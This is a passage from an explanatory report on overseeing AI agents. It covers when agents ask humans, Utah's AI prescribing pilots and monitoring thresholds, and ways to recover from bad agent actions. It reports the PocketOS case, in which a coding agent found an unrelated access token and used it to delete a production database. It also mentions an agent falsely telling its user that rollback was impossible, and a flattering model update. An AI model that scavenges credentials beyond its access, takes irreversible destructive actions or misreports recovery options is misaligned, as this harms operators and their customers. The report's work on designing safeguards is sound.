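| Situations arise with enough randomness, or the class is learnable in the stricter sense | Doubtful. A fraudster can choose exactly the situation that fools the agent |
| An action the mentor chose in one situation is about as safe in a similar one | Often, but one "not" in an email can reverse its meaning |
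| The agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are | No. Reliably detecting unfamiliar input is an unsolved problem |
| The agent observes everything relevant | No. It can't see a supplier's true finances |
| The agent chooses from a finite list of actions | Only if it fills in a form with fixed options, not if it writes emails |
| The range of situations doesn't grow too fast | No guarantee in an open world |

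The sixth row is the transfer assumption, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Under this assumption, if the agent is in situation x but takes the mentor's action for situation x′, the safety of that action differs from the safety of the mentor's action for x by at most L × the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant the agent doesn't need to know. Without some such assumption, one untested difference between situations could lead to disaster, and they prove that even a learnable class of rules and random situations are not enough to prevent it.

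Distance is also why the questions become rare so slowly. If a situation takes n numbers to describe, the main term in the 2025 bound on the share of questions is T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the bound shrinks but doesn't predict how often a real agent would ask.

| Numbers that describe a situation | Main term after 1 million choices | Growth in choices needed to halve it |
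| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 10 | 53% | 4.2 million times |
| 100 | 93% | about 6 × 10⁶⁰ times |

The purchasing agent would need almost 14 years to place a million orders, and a language model's internal representation of an email contains thousands of numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the share barely falls when n is large and that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. A real agent could start with more information than their algorithm, which begins with none and learns only by asking. A language model already contains a great deal of information about purchasing, and the factory has years of its buyers' decisions. Plaut and colleagues expect that such initial data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

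The company can still copy both kinds of question. Software outside the model could compare each order with those buyers have approved, and make the agent ask a buyer whenever the supplier is new or the terms are unusual. It could also send a buyer a small random sample of the familiar-looking orders, to detect errors the comparison misses. The company shouldn't let the model alone decide when to ask, since an agent that mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one won't ask.

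The software's idea of "similar" has to include whatever makes an order dangerous, such as an advance deposit.

### The price of a question

If irreversible actions are as rare as in Anthropic's sample, an agent that asks only before taking them needs about four approvals in a 500-call task. The purchasing agent is a harder case because all of its 200 daily orders are binding. At three minutes each, checking them takes a buyer ten hours a day. If the buyer's time costs $60 an hour, each check costs $3. If 1 percent of orders are bad and each bad order loses $2,000, the expected loss is $20 per order, so the checks pay for themselves if the buyer catches at least 15 percent of the bad orders.

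This is harder than it sounds, because the buyer sees 198 good orders for every two bad ones. Someone who has approved hundreds of good orders in a row may stop reading them. The company would then spend $600 a day on approvals that prevent little, and other staff might take fewer precautions because they believe somebody has checked.

Limiting the number of questions an agent can ask is one way to protect people's attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested such an "interruption budget" with eight language models on 382 tasks in retail, airline, telecoms and online shopping. Another language model played the customer and revealed preferences only when asked. After one, two or three optional questions, the software blocked any more and the agent had to continue without an answer.

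The researchers also measured how burdensome the questions were:

attention cost = Σ (1 + reading effort + avoidability)

The sum covers all the optional questions an agent asks in a task. A language model scores each question's reading effort and avoidability from 0 to 1. A question is avoidable if, for example, the customer has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. A clear question with a reading effort of 0.2 and an avoidability of 0.5 adds 1.7 to the sum. When two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, they found the one with the higher sum more tiring in 75 percent of the judgements that weren't ties.

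Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per task and earned an average of 49.4 points out of 100. About 14 of those points came from asking.

| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Points lost | Share of total score kept | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

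The last column better measures the loss from the limit, because the agents would have earned most of their score without asking anything. A limit of one question removes half of the benefit of asking. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much people mind being interrupted. The researchers estimate that a limit suits users who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of attention cost.

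Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention their questions required by only 16 percent. A program that estimated whether each question was worth asking did not reduce it. Only the hard limit reliably controlled how often the agents asked.

Some models also asked much better questions than others. On the telecoms tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, but the newer GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13 percent, with little loss of reward. This check removed 20 percent of the questions with the lowest value scores but only 5 percent of those with the highest. Without the record, the check lowered both the reward and the value of the questions at the same level of demand on the user's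 attention.

Asking too little was sometimes the bigger problem. In the shopping tasks, even agents with no limit on questions discovered only 31 percent of the customers' hidden requirements. The results also depend on how much the simulated customers volunteer. In a smaller test with GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, the review raised the score by 11.7 points when customers disclosed only what the agent asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points when customers followed the benchmarks' original instructions.

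These experiments concern convenience more than safety. The score measures completed tasks, so a question that prevents a disaster counts no more than one that finds the right shoe size. Zhang and colleagues exempted confirmations required by the company's rules from the limit on questions, and an agent that buys steel needs the same exemption. Otherwise it might use up its three questions on delivery dates and then have to decide alone whether to pay a deposit. If nobody answers a question that an irreversible action depends on, the software should hold the action back.

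### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot in Utah gradually replaces asking beforehand with checking afterwards. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that an AI system from Nolla Health has been prescribing acne treatments to adults without an office visit since autumn 2026. The system uses facial images and structured clinical data to choose from preapproved treatments. It offers only topical treatments and doesn't cover severe acne.

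A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then prescribes by itself, and a physician reviews its decisions daily until the 500th patient. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week until the pilot ends on October 5, 2027. (ASCO AI in Oncology describes the second stage as covering 500 patients, which could mean 600 in total.)

Thresholds of 100 and 500 patients are far too low to detect rare harm. By the rule of three, finding no serious harm in 100 patients rules out only rates above about 1 in 33, and finding none in 500 rules out only rates above about 1 in 167. If the system seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 10 percent chance that any of the first 100 is harmed and a 39 percent chance that any of the first 500 is. If it harms one in 10,000, the chance of even one case among 500 is about 5 percent.

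They work better for common disagreements between the system and physicians. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with over 96 percent of its recommendations in real cases. If a physician would have decided differently in 4 percent of 500 decisions, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a doubling of the rate.

Agreement is a surrogate metric, however. The physician can spot a treatment that doesn't fit the photographs or the patient's answers, but can't tell from them how the patient's skin will react weeks later. If the photographs mislead both the system and the physician, they will agree on the wrong treatment.

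Harm that appears late could go undetected in all three stages because the thresholds depend on the number of patients rather than on time. If 50 patients signed up each day, the system would start prescribing by itself after two days and move to weekly samples after ten, before most patients could tell whether their treatment was working. The state could instead count patients towards the threshold only after a follow-up at, say, three months. This would delay a popular app by little more than three months, but if sign-ups were slow, nearly the whole pilot could pass before 500 patients had completed their follow-up.

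Weekly sampling also weakens oversight just as the number of patients grows. Suppose the system treats 1,000 patients a week, a physician checks 50 of them, and one prescription in 1,000 contains a dangerous error that any physician would recognise. The sample has a 5 percent chance of including that week's error, so finding the first one would take 20 weeks on average. A daily review of every case would find each error within a day.

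For mild acne, the plan may still be reasonable. A physician who finds a mistake the next day can tell the patient to stop using a cream, usually before it does lasting damage. This resembles the third row of the table on waiting, where acting at once is best because someone can easily reverse a mistake. The fixed list of treatments also limits the worst possible outcome, which a clean record of 500 patients can't do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company a further incentive for caution by barring it from using its terms of service to exclude liability for physical harm from the system's outputs.

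Other Utah pilots set larger thresholds for riskier medicines. In a pilot with the company Legion, the system must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality or signs of mania. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets the system pass the first stage only if physicians agree with more than 98 percent of its first 250 decisions, and the second only if they agree with more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. The system can therefore pass with up to four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. With that many, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3.6 percent after the first stage and about 1.6 percent after the second.

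An earlier pilot lets an AI from Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including ones for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If those 1,250 patients each renewed one drug and were spread evenly across the drugs, each drug would have six or seven patients. Finding no mistakes would then provide almost no evidence about any particular drug, and a mistake with one of them could be much harder to reverse than a poor choice of acne cream.

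Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system generally agreed with physicians in its first five months, but that the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It has also begun an independent review, so the evidence no longer depends only on the company's physicians.

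## Recovering after a bad action

Approvals and budgets reduce the number of bad orders, but some will still get through. The factory may then have to restore the previous version of the agent, the agent's memory and task records, and whatever the order changed outside the agent. Each of these has to be restored separately.

| What to restore | On a news site | For the purchasing agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
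| The old policy | Switch back to the previous model | The same, if the old version still works with current data |
| Memory and task state | At most, drop the bad policy's clicks from the training data | Correct false notes about suppliers, but keep the record of open orders |
| Effects in the world | Almost nothing | Cancel contracts, recover payments, warn people who relied on the orders |

A recommender mostly needs the first row, which is also all that OpenAI could restore when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update.

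### Correcting the agent's memory

Suppose the new version of the purchasing agent wrongly noted that a supplier gives discounts for advance deposits. If the company restores the old version but keeps the note, the old version may start paying deposits too. If the company deletes all the notes, the agent loses track of its open orders and may place them again. So the company has to remove the false note and everything the agent concluded from it, but keep the record of what the agent did.

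*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that records which earlier entries each new entry is based on. In the paper's example, an agent wrongly records that order 841 qualifies for a refund. When someone retracts that belief, the program revokes the conclusions that depend on it and withdraws the affected summaries until the agent can rebuild them. It also finds the actions that relied on the belief and marks the reversible ones for compensation. If the agent has already paid the refund, the program records it as "leaked".

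The program only logs that compensation is needed, and someone else has to carry it out. It can't trace a conclusion whose source the agent never recorded. It also gives each tool a fixed label, so it doesn't detect when a refund can no longer be stopped.

Li and colleagues' program was the only one of nine methods that prevented every harmful action in tests with all five language models. They wrote the 90 main test cases to contain the kinds of memory error that the program handles, so the result doesn't show how common such errors are in real use.

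### Why a restart can pay twice

Long-running agents often save checkpoints, which are copies of their progress, so that they can continue after a crash. A checkpoint covers the agent but not the bank:

1. The agent saves a checkpoint in which a $5,000 invoice is unpaid.
2. It sends the payment, and the bank carries it out.
3. The agent's server crashes before the agent saves its new state.
4. The agent restarts from the checkpoint, finds the invoice unpaid and pays it again.

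*Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) includes repeated external actions and partly applied changes among the failures that can leave a service looking healthy. After the double payment, both the agent and the bank would report success.

The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label sent with the payment. If the bank receives the same key again, it returns the first result instead of paying again. Software outside the model should create the key from the invoice and save it before the agent pays. A language model that restarts may word its request differently or generate a new key, and the bank would treat the request as a new payment. Email has no such protection, so an agent that can't tell whether it sent "agreed, please ship 500" has to check the outbox or ask the supplier.

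Deliberately restoring an old checkpoint causes the same problem on a larger scale. If the company restores Monday's checkpoint on Wednesday, the agent loses its record of two days of work, which is 400 orders at full volume. The company therefore has to keep the list of orders and payments outside the checkpoint and make the agent compare its restored state with that list before acting.

### When a compensation fails

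Database researchers worked out a method for undoing a chain of completed steps long before AI agents existed. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, in *Sagas* (1987), divided a long job into short transactions and paired each transaction T with a compensating transaction C. If the third step of a saga fails, the system runs

T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁

so it compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. Unlike a restored backup, this leaves traces. A cancelled booking still appears in the hotel's records, and other guests may have chosen another hotel while the room was taken.

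Suppose an agent arranges for an engineer to inspect a supplier's plant. It buys a $600 flight and reserves a hotel room, then finds that the plant has no free date for the inspection. The agent cancels the hotel without charge. It then tries to cancel the flight, but the airline refuses because the ticket is non-refundable. The company is left with a ticket but no room or inspection, so the agent has neither completed the trip nor restored the original situation. If a manager would rather keep the flight and visit another supplier nearby, somebody has to book the hotel again, perhaps at a higher price.

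If the airline's website had timed out, the agent could have retried. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested either a backup procedure or manual intervention for a final refusal. The agent could also have checked the ticket's terms before it cancelled the room, or booked the inspection first and the flight last, in line with Zhai and colleagues' result on irreversible steps.

The longer a saga is, the less likely it is to be fully undone, even if each compensation is fairly reliable. If each one independently works 95 percent of the time, two will both work about 90 percent of the time, but ten will all work only about 60 percent of the time.

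### Undo systems for agents

*GoEX* (2024), by Patil, Zhang and colleagues, was an early proposal for recovering from agents' bad actions. It argued that people can often judge an action more easily after seeing its result, so an agent could act first if the user could still undo the action. The system could hold back a database change until the user accepted it, keep old versions of files, or call a web service's function for reversing the action. If an action could not be undone, the system would limit the damage by restricting the agent's permissions. *GoEX* was mainly a design with a prototype, and later systems focused on the recovery step.

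*SagaLLM* (2025), by Chang and Geng, applies sagas to language models. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the system generates compensating actions while it plans the task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. A model that misreads an airline's terms when planning a purchase may repeat the error when planning the compensation. Chang and Geng tested the system on planning exercises, such as rearranging a Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay, which did not involve a real airline that could refuse a refund.

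Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's list of compensations on customer service tasks. It improved the average task score in only seven of 18 combinations of model and company. The largest gain was about 0.13 points, for a small model on telecoms tasks, and the largest loss was 0.24 points, on the shop tasks. The two models that did best without any safeguard scored lower with it at all three companies. These scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how often a compensation worked. The full SagaLLM might also do better than this simplified version.

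*STRATUS* (2025) repairs faults in cloud computing systems, where an agent's attempted fix can easily cause a second outage. It applies a rule called transactional no-regression:

severity after the attempt ≤ severity before the attempt

Suppose three services are down. The system saves a checkpoint, and an agent then runs a limited series of repair commands. If four services are down afterwards, another agent undoes the commands from last to first, and the system can try a different repair, starting again with the original three failures. If only two are down, the repair stays. The system may get worse during an attempt, but a failed attempt doesn't become the starting point for the next one. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) describes this rule as acting as a rollback mechanism.

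On two sets of simulated cloud faults, STRATUS's success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier repair agents. The comparison covers the whole system, so undo may account for only part of the gain. The rule also requires that the undo commands work, that nobody else changes the system in the meantime, and that the severity score includes the damage. For example, deleting an unused backup could pass because it takes no service down. For the purchasing agent, the severity of a bad order is unknown for 30 days, and whether the order can be undone depends partly on the supplier.

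Systems that can roll back an agent's decisions are still rare in research. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory or other lasting records. Only 27 (6 percent) offered any rollback for decisions based on those records, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after the records had become corrupted, or what resources it required. The survey isn't exhaustive, but its searches targeted work on rollback and similar controls, so a neutral search would probably have found an even smaller share.

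### Undo windows that expire

Most undo functions work only for a limited time. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes software for AI assistants that stores the inverse of each reversible action in a buffer, which can use up to half of the computer's memory by default. When the buffer is full, the program drops the oldest entries and can no longer undo those actions. Metere treats them as implicitly committed, although nobody has reviewed or approved them.

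When an undo buffer holds a fixed number of entries, the more changes an agent makes, the less time there is to undo each one. A buffer of 1,000 entries covers five days if the agent makes 200 changes a day, but only half a day if it makes 2,000. A time limit can also expire while staff are away. If an agent deletes a file at six on Friday evening and the company has 48 hours to restore it, the deletion becomes permanent before anyone returns on Monday.

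An action needs approval beforehand if people would need longer to notice and repair a mistake than the period in which the action can be undone. For example, an order needs prior approval if the right to cancel it expires before anyone can judge whether it was a mistake.

### PocketOS

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It looked for another one and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also let the agent delete storage at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The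 agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database, which took nine seconds.

Deleting the volume also deleted the backups that PocketOS could see, so it restored the newest copy it could find, which was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the missing data.

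Railway did recover the data, so reports that end with its loss are out of date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced on Sunday that the data was back. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team had restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) also describes the recovery as apparently complete.

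Railway keeps both the backups that customers schedule and its own "disaster backups", which it stores at another site. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but does not say which copy Railway restored. Either way, recovery depended on a copy that the agent's command had not destroyed and on staff who could retrieve it. If the restoration itself took half an hour, PocketOS spent most of the outage waiting for someone who knew how to do it. Crane had alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, but through a public post, which is a poor substitute for an agreed emergency contact.

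Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older interface that the agent used carried them out immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to that interface and to the deletion of backups. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token's permissions, whereas Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but that Railway hadn't made the choice clear.

A company shouldn't rely on the agent, or on one screen of the hosting company's website, to tell whether data is gone for good. After the deletion during a code freeze in July 2025, the agent told its user, Jason Lemkin, that rollback was impossible. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, reports that Lemkin tried it anyway and got the data back. But in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных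 уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

### Knight Capital

Restoring old software can also make a failure worse, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital on August 1, 2012. The SEC described the sequence of events in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had been installing code for a new type of order on eight servers. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg years earlier but never removed it. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer registered when a customer's order was complete.

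While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers went back to the old code, which included Power Peg. Flagged orders kept arriving, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved especially far. The other trades stood, and Knight had to sell the shares it didn't want and buy back those it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

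Knight's rollback of the policy failed because the old software was safe only with the old meaning of the flag. The same could happen to the purchasing agent. Suppose the new version records bolts in boxes of 100, and the old version reads every quantity as single bolts. If the company restores the old version without converting the records, the agent will read an entry for 50 boxes as 50 bolts and may order thousands that the factory already has. Before restoring an old policy, the company should test it on current data with its actions blocked.

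Knight's staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. If they had cut its connection to the exchanges first, a wrong guess about the cause would have delayed the repair but added no trades.

### Preparing the recovery

Suppose the purchasing agent has misread the catalogue and placed 50 bad orders, each of which will cost the factory $2,000 if nobody acts. A sensible recovery would go in this order:

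1. Block new orders and payments by every agent that uses the catalogue, including jobs already in the queue, but still allow cancellations.
2. Copy the order log and the agent's notes before anyone changes them.
3. Ask the suppliers which orders they received, since the log may be incomplete.
4. Cancel the orders with the earliest cancellation deadlines first, and give unclear cases to a buyer.
5. Correct the notes, test the old version on the current catalogue, and only then let it place orders.

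If 30 suppliers cancel for free, 15 charge $200 each and five have already shipped, the mistake costs $13,000 instead of $100,000. Nearly all of the saving comes from contacting suppliers, because restoring the old version does not cancel any orders.

The company should rehearse recovery before it lets the agent place orders. For a database, staff can build a copy of the system, delete the data with the same permissions the agent will have, and time how long it takes to restore everything. They also need to check that work done after the backup survives, since restoring an old copy can erase it. Ten successful rehearsals, if independent, rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent. The company should also repeat the test whenever someone changes the tools or permissions.

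At least one backup has to be under a separate account whose credentials the agent can't find. A copy that the agent can delete protects against a broken disk but not against the agent, which is how PocketOS lost the backups it could see. A cap on the number of deletions wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because the agent did the damage with a single deletion.

### Harm to other people

Technical recovery usually restores the property of the company that runs the agent, but it may not help other people the action harmed. If a factory's agent orders steel by mistake and the supplier has already cut it to size, deleting the order from the factory's system does nothing for the supplier, and cancelling the contract may increase the supplier's loss. Before release, the company should name someone to contact those affected and give that person a budget and the authority to pay compensation. Otherwise,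 each firm involved can leave the job to another. In the PocketOS case, Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway while helping the rental firms himself.

Some losses remain even after a perfect restoration. Railway recovered the database on Sunday, too late to help the people who had come for their cars on Saturday. The factory can't take back a price limit that its agent has disclosed. Knight's trading partners were entitled to keep most of their trades, and cancelling those trades would have moved the loss to people who had done nothing wrong. If faulty parts have injured someone, the company can pay for treatment and recall the remaining parts, but it can't undo the injury.
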